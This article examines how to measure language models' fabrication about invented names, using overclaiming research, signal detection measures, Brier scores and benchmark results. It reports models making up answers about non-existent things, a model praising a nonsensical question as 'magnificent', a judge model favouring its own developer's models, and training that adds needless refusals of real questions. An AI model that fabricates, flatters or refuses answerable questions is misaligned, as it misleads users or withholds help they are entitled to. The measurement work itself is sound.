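One of Ashita Orbis' own examples suggests the opposite. Without reasoning, Gemini 3 Pro replied that there was "zero attributable elasticity". With reasoning, it called the same question "magnificent" and drew on several theories to answer it. Ashita Orbis thinks the second reply shows a deeper understanding, but it would probably have led a user to think that the question made sense.

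That is also the best defence of the scoring rule, and Ashita Orbis accepts it as reasonable. If someone asks how to treat a made-up illness and the model mentions in passing that the name is unusual before setting out a treatment plan, the patient may follow the plan and get no benefit from whatever the model detected. For anyone deciding whether to rely on a chatbot, what it tells the user is the right thing to score.

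The judges' reliability is a separate concern. Ashita Orbis found that they disagreed on 30 percent of the replies, and that Gemini gave the middle score only 5 percent of the time, compared with about 20 percent for the other two. GPT-5.2 rated OpenAI's models 0.26 points higher on the two-point scale than the other judges did, while Claude rated Anthropic's models very slightly lower than the others did. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that allows for chance, was 0.80 when it accounted for the order of the three scores. By convention, firm conclusions require at least 0.80 and tentative ones 0.67, so the ranking is good enough to separate 91 percent from 48 percent, but probably not 48 percent from 45 percent.

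Ashita Orbis proposes giving each reply two scores, one for whether the model showed any sign of noticing the problem and one for how clearly it told the user. The reply about "Fiduciary Intensity" would score high on the first and low on the second. A model that never noticed would score low on both, and its developer would have a different fault to fix. The same two scores would suit invented names, where a model can call a term unfamiliar in one sentence and define it in the next.

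## Measuring calibration with matched real and invented items

A test that used only invented names would favour a model that objects to everything, even with Ashita Orbis' two scores. It also couldn't measure *calibration*, the agreement between stated confidence and how often answers are right, because every answer that supplied content would be wrong.

The real items added to such a test should resemble the invented ones in every way except that they exist. Psychologists have tested people in roughly this way for decades.

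### The Over-Claiming Questionnaire

*Overclaiming* means claiming to know things that do not exist. *The Over-Claiming Technique* (Paulhus, Harms and colleagues, 2003) traces the term to a 1972 consumer survey by Phillips and Clancy. They asked people to rate how familiar they were with items that were all invented, then added up the ratings.

Paulhus and colleagues instead mixed invented items, or *foils*, with real ones. Their questionnaire has 150 names and terms in ten subjects, from physical sciences to popular culture, with 12 real items and 3 foils in each. People rate each item from 0 ("never heard of it") to 6 ("know it very well"). Claiming to know a real item is a *hit*, and claiming to know a foil is a *false alarm*.

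In one study, 137 Canadian students claimed at least some familiarity with 44 percent of the real items and 25 percent of the invented ones. The second figure is hard to interpret without the first. A student who claims a quarter of the invented items and nearly all the real ones probably knows a lot and overclaims a little, while a student who claims a quarter of each can't tell them apart. Paulhus and colleagues rejected the false-alarm rate (the share of invented items claimed) as a measure of overclaiming because it often rises and falls with the hit rate (the share of real items claimed), and so mixes exaggeration with real knowledge.

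### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory separates the two. It assumes that every name seems familiar to some degree, and that the respondent claims to know a name when its familiarity passes a cut-off. Real names seem more familiar on average, but the two groups overlap. If familiarity follows a bell curve of the same width in both groups, the hit rate *H* and the false-alarm or fabrication rate *F* give two measures:

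*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

The function *z* converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that *z*(0.50) is 0, *z*(0.84) is about 1 and *z*(0.16) is about −1. Sensitivity, *d*′, is the distance between the peaks of the two curves in standard deviations, and is zero for someone who can't tell real from invented. The criterion, *c*, is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between the peaks. A negative value means that the respondent claims knowledge readily, and a positive one means that they hold back. (Paulhus and colleagues reverse the sign, so that a high score means more claiming.)

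Here are two hypothetical models:

| Model | *H* | *F* | *z*(*H*) | *z*(*F*) | *d*′ | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.40 | 1.64 | −0.25 | 1.90 | −0.70 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.08 | 0.52 | −1.41 | 1.93 | 0.44 |

Models A and B tell real names from invented ones about equally well, although Model B fabricates a fifth as often and would look far better on a test of invented names alone. If Model A raised its cut-off until it claimed only 8 percent of the invented names, it would claim about 69 percent of the real ones, almost exactly Model B's rate.

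The same formulas apply to the earlier example, in which permission to abstain cut a model's fabrication rate from 40 to 10 percent. If the share of real items the model answered fell from 90 to 60 percent, *d*′ stayed at 1.53 and only the criterion moved. If that share fell only to 87 percent, *d*′ rose from 1.53 to 2.41.

If a model fabricates on none of 50 invented items, *z*(0) is minus infinity and *d*′ has no finite value. Researchers usually add a half to the count and one to the total, which turns 0 out of 50 into about 1 percent, but *d*′ then depends heavily on the correction. A larger or harder set of items is a better solution.

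The two curves may also differ in width, since real names run from world-famous to almost unknown. If they do, *d*′ will change somewhat with the cut-off even if the respondent's knowledge stays the same. Graded ratings help because, as the Paulhus Lab notes, they let researchers plot the hit rate against the false-alarm rate at several cut-offs. Paulhus and colleagues calculated both measures at all six cut-offs on their scale and averaged the results. With a language model, a tester could ask for a rating or strengthen the permission to abstain in steps.

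### When most names are real

Half the names in a balanced test are invented, but in ordinary use the share is presumably much smaller. If *b* is the share of invented names, then the share of a model's claims to knowledge that concern invented names is

*bF* / [*bF* + (1 − *b*)*H*].

When half the names are invented, the invented share of the names Model A claims to know is 0.40/(0.40 + 0.95), or about 30 percent. When one name in a hundred is invented, it is about 0.4 percent. The corresponding figures for Model B are about 10 and 0.1 percent. Model A's sensitivity and criterion are the same in both settings, so the figure in a headline such as "30 percent of the things this model claims to know do not exist" mostly reflects the proportion of invented names in the test.

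Which model is better also depends on the share of invented names. Suppose that users ask about 10,000 names, of which 100 are invented. Model A fabricates answers about 40 of the invented names and declines to answer about 495 real ones. Model B fabricates only 8 answers but declines 2,970 real names. Model B therefore avoids 32 fabrications but adds 2,475 needless refusals, so it is better only if a fabrication does more than about 77 times as much harm as a refusal. That could be true for invented medicines but is unlikely for invented bookshops. If the test used equal numbers of real and invented names, Model B would be better even if a fabrication did slightly less harm than a refusal.

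These calculations assume that a model can err on a real name only by declining it. Either model could also recognise a real institute but give the wrong founding date, and neither *H* nor *F* would count that error.

### People who feel like experts

Paulhus and colleagues found that their two measures were related to different traits. Students who were better at telling real items from foils did better on an IQ test. Those who more readily claimed to know items scored higher on a narcissism questionnaire and rated their own intelligence more highly than their IQ scores warranted.

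In a second study of 239 students, some read a warning that certain items did not exist, while others read only that certain items were very difficult. Students who noticed the warning claimed to know less. Narcissistic students still claimed more than others, by about the same margin, so the warning seems to have raised everyone's cut-off for claiming knowledge without changing who overclaimed.

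*Does the Over-Claiming Questionnaire measure over-claiming?* (2016) cast doubt on the link with self-flattery. In a large community sample, readiness to claim was unrelated to most measures of self-enhancement but consistently related to careless answering. The formulas help explain this result. Someone who ticks ratings at random has a criterion of about zero, whereas the average rates of the 137 students imply one of about 0.4 at the lowest cut-off, so the careless respondent seems readier to claim knowledge. The criterion describes how people respond but not why, and it is safest to read it the same way for a language model.

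A more specific explanation is that people judge how well they know a term by how much they think they know about its subject. Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning (2015), in *When Knowledge Knows No Bounds*, found that people who rated their own financial knowledge highly were more likely to claim knowledge of invented financial terms, whatever they actually knew. The Association for Psychological Science's *Self-Proclaimed Experts More Vulnerable to the Illusion of Knowledge* describes one experiment in which 100 people rated their knowledge of 12 real terms, such as "inflation" and "home equity", and three invented ones: "pre-rated stocks", "fixed-rate deduction" and "annualized credit". Warning people that some terms were made up did not weaken the link between feeling like an expert and overclaiming, which suggests that they were not simply trying to impress.

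Atir and colleagues then tested whether feeling like an expert causes overclaiming. They randomly assigned people to an easy quiz on famous American cities, a hard quiz on obscure places, or no quiz. The easy quiz made people feel more knowledgeable about geography, and they then claimed more familiarity with non-existent places such as Cashmere, Oregon. All three groups recognised the real places, such as Philadelphia. This is good evidence that feeling knowledgeable causes overclaiming, because the quiz can't have taught anyone about places that do not exist. Cashmere is a poor example, though, because some people may have been thinking of the real Cashmere in neighbouring Washington State.

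People with more real expertise in a subject, by contrast, overclaimed slightly less when Atir and colleagues combined 17 of their own studies, as reported in the management journal OBHDP (2024). In later work summarised in OBHDP (2025), the same researchers found that people claimed more knowledge of invented terms such as "reversed index" when the list also contained familiar terms such as "bond" and "debt" than when it contained obscure ones such as "hurdle rate". Recognising the familiar terms apparently made them feel that they knew the subject.

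The choice of real items in a questionnaire can change the false-alarm rate as well as the hit rate. A tester who gives a language model a list of names in one prompt may get a similar effect. Asking about each name in a separate conversation prevents this.

### The Remain Party and the Pirate Party

De Geus and Green (2021) report a larger test of the same idea in *Attention! The meanings of attention to politics in surveys*. In June 2019, just after the European Parliament elections, they asked 9,426 members of a British online panel which political parties they had heard of. Seven of the parties were real and five were invented.

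| Real party | Percent who had heard of it | Invented party | Percent who had heard of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brexit Party | 91 | Remain Party | 37 |
| Scottish National Party | 89 | Leave Means Leave Party | 16 |
| Official Monster Raving Loony Party | 79 | Friends of the Environment | 14 |
| Plaid Cymru | 78 | Pro-Business Alliance | 10 |
| Change UK | 78 | Men's Equality Party | 5 |
| Women's Equality Party | 19 | | |
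| Pirate Party | 13 | | |

More people claimed to have heard of the invented Remain Party than of the real Women's Equality Party and Pirate Party combined. Several real parties had campaigned to remain in the European Union, so some respondents may have thought the name described one of them. "Leave Means Leave" was a real campaign group, and "Friends of the Environment" sounds like the charity Friends of the Earth.

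The table also shows why real and invented items need to match. The average recognition rate was 64 percent for the real parties and 16 percent for the invented ones, which gives a *d*′ of about 1.3. But five of the seven real parties were well known. With only the Women's Equality Party and the Pirate Party as real items, the hit rate would be 16 percent and *d*′ about zero. The public could reliably distinguish only the well-known parties from the invented ones. A test that pairs invented names with famous ones can likewise overstate how well a language model distinguishes real entities from invented ones.

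De Geus and Green focused mainly on people who said they paid close attention to politics. Each extra point of attention on a scale from 0 to 10 multiplied the odds of recognising Change UK by about 1.36, but it also multiplied the odds of "recognising" the Leave Means Leave Party by about 1.15. The figure for the Remain Party was only 1.03.

De Geus and Green divided people by their knowledge of the European Union. Among those with little knowledge, more attentive people were more likely to say they recognised both real and invented parties, as a lower cut-off would produce. Among those who knew more, attention made no difference to recognition of the Leave Means Leave Party and slightly reduced recognition of the Remain Party. This fits the British survey on the two invented bills, where interest and knowledge had opposite effects.

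However, the measure of knowledge is flawed because all four of its true-or-false statements, such as "Switzerland is an EU member", were false. Someone who tends to say "true" would therefore score low on knowledge, and might also tend to say that they had heard of a party. Including some true statements would have separated ignorance from a habit of agreeing.

### A model that learned to decline

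In *Assessing the nature of large language models*, Speed (2023) made an early attempt to give the Over-Claiming Questionnaire to a language model, as part of a set of psychological tests for GPT-3.5. Speed hoped it would capture the model's tendency to make things up, but dropped it after GPT-3.5 got a perfect score twice.

GPT-3.5 did make things up, but on the questionnaire it only had to rate how familiar a name was, and "never heard of it" was one of the ratings. That is much easier than answering a question that presumes the thing exists. The real items come from lists of what an educated American should know, so nearly all of them will have been in the training text of a model trained on much of the internet. The foils may have been there too.

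More recent tests do find errors of both kinds. *Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler and colleagues, 2026) studied *supervised fine-tuning*, which trains a model to imitate example replies. If the examples contain facts that the model never learned, it may learn to answer even when it doesn't know. The paper's remedy, *Recall Rewrite*, tests the model on each claim in the examples and removes the claims it can't consistently recall. If too little is left to answer the question, the method replaces the example reply with a refusal.

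Becker and colleagues trained versions of the small model Qwen 3 4B with and without this remedy and tested them on UnknownBench, which has three sets of questions. One set asks about invented concepts, another replaces nouns in ordinary questions with invented concepts, and the third contains false premises about real things. The researchers balanced each set so half the questions were answerable.

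They report *recall*, *R*, the share of unanswerable questions that the model refused, and *precision*, *P*, the share of its refusals that were on unanswerable questions. In a balanced set, the share of answerable questions that it wrongly refused is therefore

*R*(1 − *P*) / *P*.

The hit rate is one minus this share, and the fabrication rate is one minus the recall. The table gives the refusal rates in percent and the sensitivity and criterion calculated from them.

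| Questions | Training | Refused unanswerable | Refused answerable | *d*′ | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented concepts | Standard | 44 | 12 | 1.04 | −0.67 |
| Invented concepts | Recall Rewrite | 66 | 27 | 1.05 | −0.10 |
| Replaced nouns | Standard | 51 | 24 | 0.72 | −0.34 |
| Replaced nouns | Recall Rewrite | 79 | 47 | 0.88 | 0.37 |
| False premises | Standard | 57 | 12 | 1.37 | −0.52 |
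| False premises | Recall Rewrite | 64 | 23 | 1.12 | −0.20 |

Recall Rewrite cut the fabrication rate on invented concepts from 56 to 34 percent, but the model became no better at telling them from real ones. It just declined to answer more often, including on more than a quarter of the real concepts. Sensitivity rose somewhat on questions with replaced nouns and fell on those with false premises.

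Becker and colleagues conclude that Recall Rewrite improves refusal behaviour, though they acknowledge the extra false refusals. They rely on the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, and Recall Rewrite had the highest F1 in all three sets. But F1 is a generous measure here, because a model that refused every question would have a recall of 100 percent, a precision of 50 percent and an F1 of 66.7 percent. On invented concepts, standard training scored 56.4 percent and Recall Rewrite 68.8 percent, so refusing everything would have scored about 10 points higher than standard training and only about 2 points lower than Recall Rewrite.

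Accuracy on invented concepts also rose, from 66.1 to 69.9 percent, even though sensitivity did not. Accuracy in a balanced set is highest when the criterion is zero, and Recall Rewrite moved the criterion closer to zero. That is an improvement for people whose questions are half unanswerable, but it could well make results worse for those who ask mostly about real things.

Some of the refusals on real concepts may have been right, because a model this small will not know every real concept. A test of calibration depends on whether the model knows a concept, rather than whether the concept is real. One solution is to use three groups of names: real ones on which the model has already answered simple questions correctly, real but obscure ones, and invented ones. If the model declines the obscure names as often as the invented ones, its refusals reflect what it doesn't know. If it declines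 only the invented ones, the obscure names may be more familiar to it than the tester thought, or something about the invented names may show that they are invented.

### The probability that orrenite is real

A yes-or-no reply hides how close the decision was. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, used a finer measure, which they took from Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-Training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*. They asked a model whether a named thing was real or fictional, wrote the first words of its reply ("It is"), and read off the probabilities it gave to "real" and "fictional" as the next word. The model's probability that the thing is real is

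*p* = *P*(real) / [*P*(real) + *P*(fictional)],

averaged over three wordings and three system prompts.

Twenty-four pairs matched an invented name with a real thing of the same kind, such as the mineral "orrenite" with olivine and the "Ondari River" with the Irrawaddy. Another 24 matched something from well-known fiction with a real counterpart, such as Hogwarts with Eton College. The *reality separation* is the average probability for the real things minus the average for the unreal ones.

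For the original Qwen3-8B model, the average was 0.946 for the real things and 0.008 for the invented ones, a separation of 0.938. This is close to perfect, but the test was fairly easy. The wording openly suggests that the thing may be fictional, and some of the names are easy to rule out. A model that has learned the full lists of chemical elements and oceans can reject "element vantalium" and the "Zathrian Ocean" because they aren't on those lists. A model couldn't learn a complete list of rivers, towns or painters, so rejecting an invented one is a better sign that it can recognise an unfamiliar name.

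Sutradhar and Roger used the measure to check for side effects of training models on documents that treat a false fact as true. In 25 models, each trained on one such fact, the average probability for unrelated invented things rose from 0.008 to 0.343. The average for real things barely changed, at 0.963. In a single model trained on many facts, each stated in its prompt, the average for the invented things was 0.116.

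The difference score alone would not have shown this. Sutradhar and Roger point out that separation can shrink because a model accepts invented things or because it doubts real ones, so both averages need reporting. For the same reason, *H* and *F* should be reported as well as the gap between them.

Even so, the results for real and invented items can depend on where researchers measure them. Nutter and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B on documents describing an AI with hidden habits, such as promoting animal welfare. Afterwards the model gave the Tyrell Corporation, from the film *Blade Runner*, a 53 percent chance of being real, up from 3 percent. By the next-word measure, the gap between real and made-up things fell from 87 to 31 points, mostly because the model rated made-up things as more likely to be real.

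Nutter and colleagues also trained a *linear probe*, a simple formula that estimates from the model's internal numbers whether it represents a statement as true. By this measure, the gap between real and made-up things fell from 30 to 10 points. The average for real things dropped from 76 to 60 percent, while the average for made-up things rose only from 45 to 50. The model had become worse at telling the two apart by both measures, but whether it had become more credulous or more doubtful depends on the measure, so a claim of either kind should name the one used.

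### What a Brier score can reveal

Next-word probabilities are only one way to get a degree of belief. A tester can also ask the model to state a percentage. The usual way to score such percentages is the *Brier score*, which meteorologists developed for weather forecasts. If *pᵢ* is the stated probability that item *i* is real, and *oᵢ* is 1 if it is real and 0 if it is invented, the score over *N* items is

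(1/*N*) Σ (*pᵢ* − *oᵢ*)²,

and lower is better. On invented items, *oᵢ* is always 0, so the score is just the average of *pᵢ*².

The Brier score on invented names is still useful because it distinguishes confident mistakes from hesitant ones. If a model gives each of 100 invented names a 0.34 probability of being real, its Brier score is about 0.12. If it gives 34 of them a probability of 1 and the rest a probability of 0, its score is 0.34. The average probability is the same in both cases, but only in the second will the model confidently send a user looking for something that does not exist.

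The score can't show whether the model is calibrated, however. The table gives the scores of four hypothetical models on a test with equal numbers of real and invented items.

| Stated probability that an item is real | Invented items | Real items | All items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% for everything | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 50% for everything | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 10% for invented items, 60% for real ones | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.085 |
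| 40% for invented items, 90% for real ones | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.085 |

The model that denies everything scores best on the invented items but worst overall. The last two models differ by a factor of 16 on the invented items but are equally good overall, much like Models A and B.

The model that assigns every item a 50 percent chance of being real has the worst score on the invented items. It is also the only one of the four that is perfectly calibrated, because half the items are real. But its ratings don't distinguish real items from invented ones, so a test should report sensitivity as well as calibration.

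Calibration also depends on how common invented names are. A name that Model A classifies as known has a 70 percent chance of being real when half the names are invented, and a 99.6 percent chance when one in a hundred is. A model trained to give 99.6 percent confidence in ordinary use would look badly overconfident in the balanced test, even if that figure was correct for the names it was trained on. The tester can either tell the model what share of the names is invented or weight the results to match the mix that users are likely to ask about.

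All of this concerns confidence that the thing exists, which differs from confidence in a particular answer about it. Suppose a model answers that an institute opened in 1987 and gives a confidence of 60 percent. That figure may be the probability that the institute exists and opened in 1987, or the probability that it opened in 1987 if it exists. If the model also gives the institute a 30 percent chance of existing, the first reading is incoherent, because the institute can't be more likely to exist and have opened in 1987 than to exist at all.

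To remove the ambiguity, a researcher can ask the model how likely it is that the institute exists, and how likely the date is to be right if it does. Multiplying the two answers gives the overall chance that the date is correct, which here is 0.3 × 0.6, or 18 percent. For an invented institute, only the first answer can be checked, so researchers need real institutes to test whether the model's 60 percent is justified.

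Abstentions further complicate the scoring of dates, because a model that declines to give a date usually states no confidence either. Suppose one model makes up a date for one invented institute in a hundred, with 90 percent confidence, and abstains on the rest, while another makes up a date for all hundred, with 30 percent confidence. If the tester leaves out abstentions, the first model has a Brier score of 0.81 and the second has a score of 0.09, which looks far better. If the tester counts each abstention as zero confidence, the first model's score falls to about 0.008 and the ranking reverses. Neither convention is wrong, but the score means little unless the tester reports the fabrication rate with it.

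## Whether answers about invented items predict answers about real ones

Most chatbot users ask about things that exist, so a model's fabrication rate on invented items matters to them mainly if it predicts mistakes about real ones. This is most plausible for obscure topics, such as rare diseases, because a model may have little more information about them than about an invented name. If the fabrication rate does predict such mistakes, models that fabricate more about invented diseases should also give more wrong answers about rare diseases.

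To test this, researchers need to measure how often each of many models fabricates answers about invented items and how often it gets questions about obscure real items wrong. The equivalent question for surveys is whether people who take sides on an invented law also take sides on real bills they know nothing about.

### People who answer more than one question

A 1986 study by Bishop and colleagues found little or no link between giving opinions on invented issues and a personality measure of willingness to admit ignorance. But the researchers who ran the British survey on the two invented bills cite that study for a different result, that people who gave such opinions were also more likely to give substantive answers to other questions.

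Both results can be true, because the first compares answers with how people describe themselves, while the second compares answers with other answers. The second is more relevant to prediction, but people who answer many questions may simply know more about politics. To show that opinions on invented laws predict empty opinions on real ones, a researcher would also need to know which real issues each person had heard of.

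If a single general trait made people answer, the same kinds of people should answer about different invented items. The British results don't fit this prediction well, since six characteristics predicted who took a side on one bill and only two did on the other. Each respondent heard about only one bill, so the survey can't show whether the same people would have taken a side on both. Question wording also matters, since in the 1986 American experiment, when interviewers offered "no opinion", none of the characteristics examined predicted who would give an opinion on any of the three invented issues.

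Andersen, Mayerl and colleagues (2023), in *Pseudo-Opinions in Online Surveys*, asked each of 1,288 adults in a German online panel to rate 14 organisations, eight real and six invented, as mostly positive or mostly negative. A random half of the sample saw a "don't know" option, and the other half could avoid answering only by clicking "continue". The table shows the percentage who gave an opinion on each invented organisation. Each figure is the sum of two rounded shares, so it may be off by a percentage point.

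| Invented organisation | "Don't know" offered | Not offered |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental Court | 63 | 86 |
| Coastal Aid Agency | 41 | 78 |
| German Nuclear Forum | 24 | 66 |
| Prague Energy Transition Initiative | 22 | 65 |
| World Space Agency | 21 | 59 |
| Herbert-Schmaar Foundation | 7 | 40 |

A survey that offered "don't know" and asked only about the Environmental Court would have found a pseudo-opinion rate of 63 percent, with a margin of error of less than 4 points. If it had asked only about the Herbert-Schmaar Foundation, whose name gives almost no clue to what it does, it would have found a rate of 7 percent, with an even smaller margin. These margins cover only the uncertainty from sampling respondents, not from choosing the item. If the six names were a random sample of possible invented names, their average rate of 30 percent would have a margin of error of about 20 points.

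Andersen and colleagues also timed the answers. People who took a second longer on average were about 3 percentage points less likely to give an opinion, while people were 52 points less likely to give one on the foundation than on the court. The name of the organisation mattered much more than response time, though response time is only one measure of how people differ.

### PhantomBench's comparison with rare concepts

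Jung and Gonen argue that invented concepts can serve as a proxy for rare real ones. This would be useful because answers about rare concepts are hard to check.

The study compared three groups of concepts: invented ones, rare ones that appeared no more than 15 times in the Dolma text collection, and common ones that appeared at least 500 times. Each group had roughly 1,000 technical terms and 1,000 to 1,200 names of events, places and creative works. Eight models answered questions about them. One of the models, OLMo 7B, was trained on Dolma, so for that model the counts show how often each name appeared in its training text.

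For each model, Jung and Gonen calculated eight abstention rates per group, one for each of the four question types on terms and on names. This gave 64 pairs of rates for comparing any two groups. Abstention on invented concepts correlated at 0.78 with abstention on rare ones, but at only 0.31 with abstention on common ones.

The models also abstained in similar ways on invented and rare concepts. A typical model would have had to change the kind of abstention in 9 percent of cases for its mix of abstentions on invented concepts to match its mix on rare ones, and in 43 percent of cases to match its mix on common ones.

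The correlation of 0.78 across the 64 pairs is good evidence that models react to invented and rare names in similar ways. It is weaker evidence about which models will do worse on rare names, because the pairs come from only eight models. If every model abstains more on questions about dates than on questions about meaning, for both invented and rare names, that alone will produce a correlation. Comparing models requires the correlation across the eight models. If that were also 0.78, its 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 0.16 to 0.96, compared with 0.66 to 0.86 for 64 independent pairs.

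Some of the similarity may also come from the most cautious models' general reluctance to answer, which they showed even on common concepts. These models seem to apply the same criterion for answering to real items as to invented ones, but this doesn't show how much they know about the real ones.

### The same abstention rate with different error rates

Jung and Gonen compared how often the models abstained, but did not mark their answers about rare concepts as right or wrong. Unlike answers about invented items, some of these will be right. If a model abstains on a share *s* of questions about rare items, and a share *q* of its answers to the rest are right, the share of questions it gets wrong is

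*w* = (1 − *s*)(1 − *q*).

Abstention rates determine only the first factor. The table shows two hypothetical models that would look identical in PhantomBench's comparison. All figures are percentages of questions.

| Model | Fabricates on invented items | Abstains on rare items | Right on rare items | Wrong on rare items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows many rare items | 40 | 60 | 30 | 10 |
| Knows few rare items | 40 | 60 | 5 | 35 |

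The second model makes three and a half times as many mistakes about real things as the first. A high correlation doesn't even show that models abstain equally often on rare and invented items. The correlation would be perfect if every model's abstention rate were exactly 20 percentage points lower on rare items than on invented ones.

Abstention does limit errors, however, because a model that answers only 10 percent of questions about rare items can't be wrong on more than 10 percent of them. So if a model abstains about as often on rare items as on invented ones, a low fabrication rate means it can make few mistakes about rare items. A high rate means that many mistakes are possible, but doesn't show that the model makes them.

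### Invented packages and real ones

The code study comes closer to testing errors on real things. Dasu and colleagues gave the 17 models 270 impossible requests and 91 solvable ones, which they made through small edits such as replacing an invented package with a real one that does the same job. The models sometimes made things up in response to the solvable requests too. For example, one used a real package called "jose" but invented a function for it.

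Across the 17 models, the hallucination rate on impossible requests correlated at 0.64 with the rate on solvable ones. Dasu and colleagues conclude that the impossible requests measure a general disposition to fabricate. With so few models, the 95 percent confidence interval for the correlation is about 0.23 to 0.86.

The results for individual models support a narrower conclusion, that the models worst on impossible requests also tend to do worse on solvable ones. The six worst made things up on 66 to 90 percent of impossible requests and 4 to 16 percent of solvable ones. Among the other eleven, the correlation between the two rates is about −0.6, largely because of MiniMax-M3, which had the lowest rate on impossible requests but a rate of 9 percent on solvable ones. Most of its failures on solvable requests were probably replies that ran out of space before reaching an answer, which the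 study counts as hallucinations. The other ten models each failed on at most two of the 91 solvable requests, and those with higher rates on impossible requests did not fail more.

The impossible requests separated weak models from stronger ones but did not predict differences among the stronger ones. DeepSeek-V3.2, for example, fabricated answers about all 22 nonexistent JavaScript and Rust packages but for none of the solvable requests. The solvable requests may have been too easy to reveal differences, since the real packages only had to do the same job and many were probably well known.

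A better test would use obscure packages whose functions are documented, so that a program could check the answers. It would also need many models of similar general ability. Weak models tend to do badly on most tests, so a correlation across models of very different ability is little help in choosing between two good ones.

### One name asked a thousand times

Any such comparison needs accurate fabrication rates, and their accuracy depends much more on the number of items than on the number of replies. For example, if a model always makes up an answer for 30 percent of invented names and always abstains on the rest, asking about 1,000 names once each will give a rate close to 30 percent, while asking about a single name 1,000 times will give either 0 or 100 percent.

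Real models are less consistent than this, so repeats do add some information. Let *ρ* be the share of the variance in replies that comes from differences between items. If a tester asks about *n* items *m* times each, the replies are worth as much as single replies about

*nm* / [1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*]

different items. Survey statisticians use the same formula when they interview several people from each neighbourhood, because neighbours tend to give similar answers.

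Dasu and colleagues found that the choice of prompt explained 34 percent of the variance in outcomes and the choice of model explained 15 percent. The table uses 0.34 for *ρ*, a true fabrication rate of 30 percent, and 1,000 replies in every row.

| Items | Repeats of each | Equivalent number of different items | Margin of error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 3 |
| 100 | 10 | 246 | 6 |
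| 10 | 100 | 29 | 17 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 3 | more than 50 |

A thousand replies about one name therefore provide about as much information about invented names in general as one reply about each of three names. They give a very precise rate for that name, but a tester who treats them as independent will wrongly report a margin of 3 points for invented names in general. The true *ρ* for a single model is probably higher than 0.34, which would make repeats even less informative, because some of the variance that neither prompts nor models explained must come from particular models reacting consistently to particular prompts.

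More recent models show the same problem on tasks that don't involve invented names. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 prompts that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture. The prompts came in 136 families of four related versions, and each model tried every prompt six times. They used these tries to estimate how often a model would answer a prompt correctly once, four times in a row, and four times in a row on all four prompts in a family. The table gives the results for some of the models, in percent.

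| Model | One try | Four tries at one prompt | Four tries at all four prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8 | 97.5 | 92.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4 | 91.5 | 73.7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2 | 87.8 | 63.0 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 83.8 | 75.8 | 44.7 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7 | 52.6 | 18.6 |

The top five models got 96 to 98 percent right on a single try but averaged 86 percent on the strictest measure. Part of that drop is unavoidable, because the strictest measure requires a model to be right 16 times instead of once.

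Repeating a prompt adds little information, as the middle column shows. If every try by Claude Fable 5.2 had an independent 93.4 percent chance of being right, it would get four in a row right only 76 percent of the time. It did so 91.5 percent of the time, because when it got a prompt right once, it nearly always got it right again. The margins of error also reflect this. Each model gave 3,264 replies, but the 2.2-point margin for Claude Fable 5.2's single-try accuracy is what about 490 independent replies would give, which is fewer than the number of prompts.

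### How many items and wordings

For a fabrication rate near 30 percent, a margin of error of 5 points requires about 320 different names, and one of 10 points requires about 80. Using the same names for every model makes comparisons more precise. If two models have true rates of 30 and 20 percent and each is tested on 100 names, the margin on the difference is about 12 points with different names for each model. With the same names, it is about 9 points if the two models' results have a correlation of 0.4 across names. The code study's figures imply roughly that correlation.

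A single item can also be unusually hard or easy for nearly every model. In the code study, 33 of the 270 prompts fooled at least 16 of the 17 models, and 10 fooled none. Kelly and colleagues describe a spatial puzzle with four versions, one of which 15 of the 18 models failed. For that version, 78 of 108 replies were wrong, compared with 11 of 324 for the other three combined. Anyone who tested only that version would conclude that most models could not solve such puzzles.

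Related versions of a prompt provide more information than repeats of the same prompt. Among the 12 best models in *Humanity's First Exam*, failures on prompts in the same family had correlations of only 0.09 to 0.20. By the formula above, four related prompts provide about as much information as 2.5 to 3 unrelated ones. But the versions often changed names, pictures or even the right answer, so they were closer to new items than to new wordings. Kelly and colleagues also kept only versions that at least one model had failed in an earlier trial, which may have affected the correlations.

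Adding items can't correct for an unusual wording if every item uses it. In the code study, the average rates under the ten framings ranged from 43 to 64 percent. Some of that spread comes from the small number of prompts in each framing, and allowing for this leaves a standard deviation of about 6 points between framings. A test that used one such framing, chosen at random, could be off by about 11 points in either direction however many items it had. With four framings the error falls to about 6 points, and with ten to about 4. A tester can use several wordings without adding prompts by spreading them across the items, instead of asking about every item in every wording. This applies only to wordings that are meant to be interchangeable, not to different questions such as whether something exists and where it happened.

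The invented names also have to come from the same category as the real ones. Jung and Gonen asked models about 5,901 invented scientific terms and 920 invented festivals. Llama 3.1 8B made up a meaning for 27 percent of the scientific terms, and Qwen 3 8B did so for 10 percent. For the festivals, the order reversed, with 5 percent for Llama and 33 percent for Qwen. With this many items, chance can't explain the reversal. If results on invented festivals don't carry over to invented scientific terms, they are unlikely to be a good guide to real scientific terms. A test meant to predict mistakes about rare diseases should use invented diseases, and it should include some real rare diseases with known facts to check the prediction.
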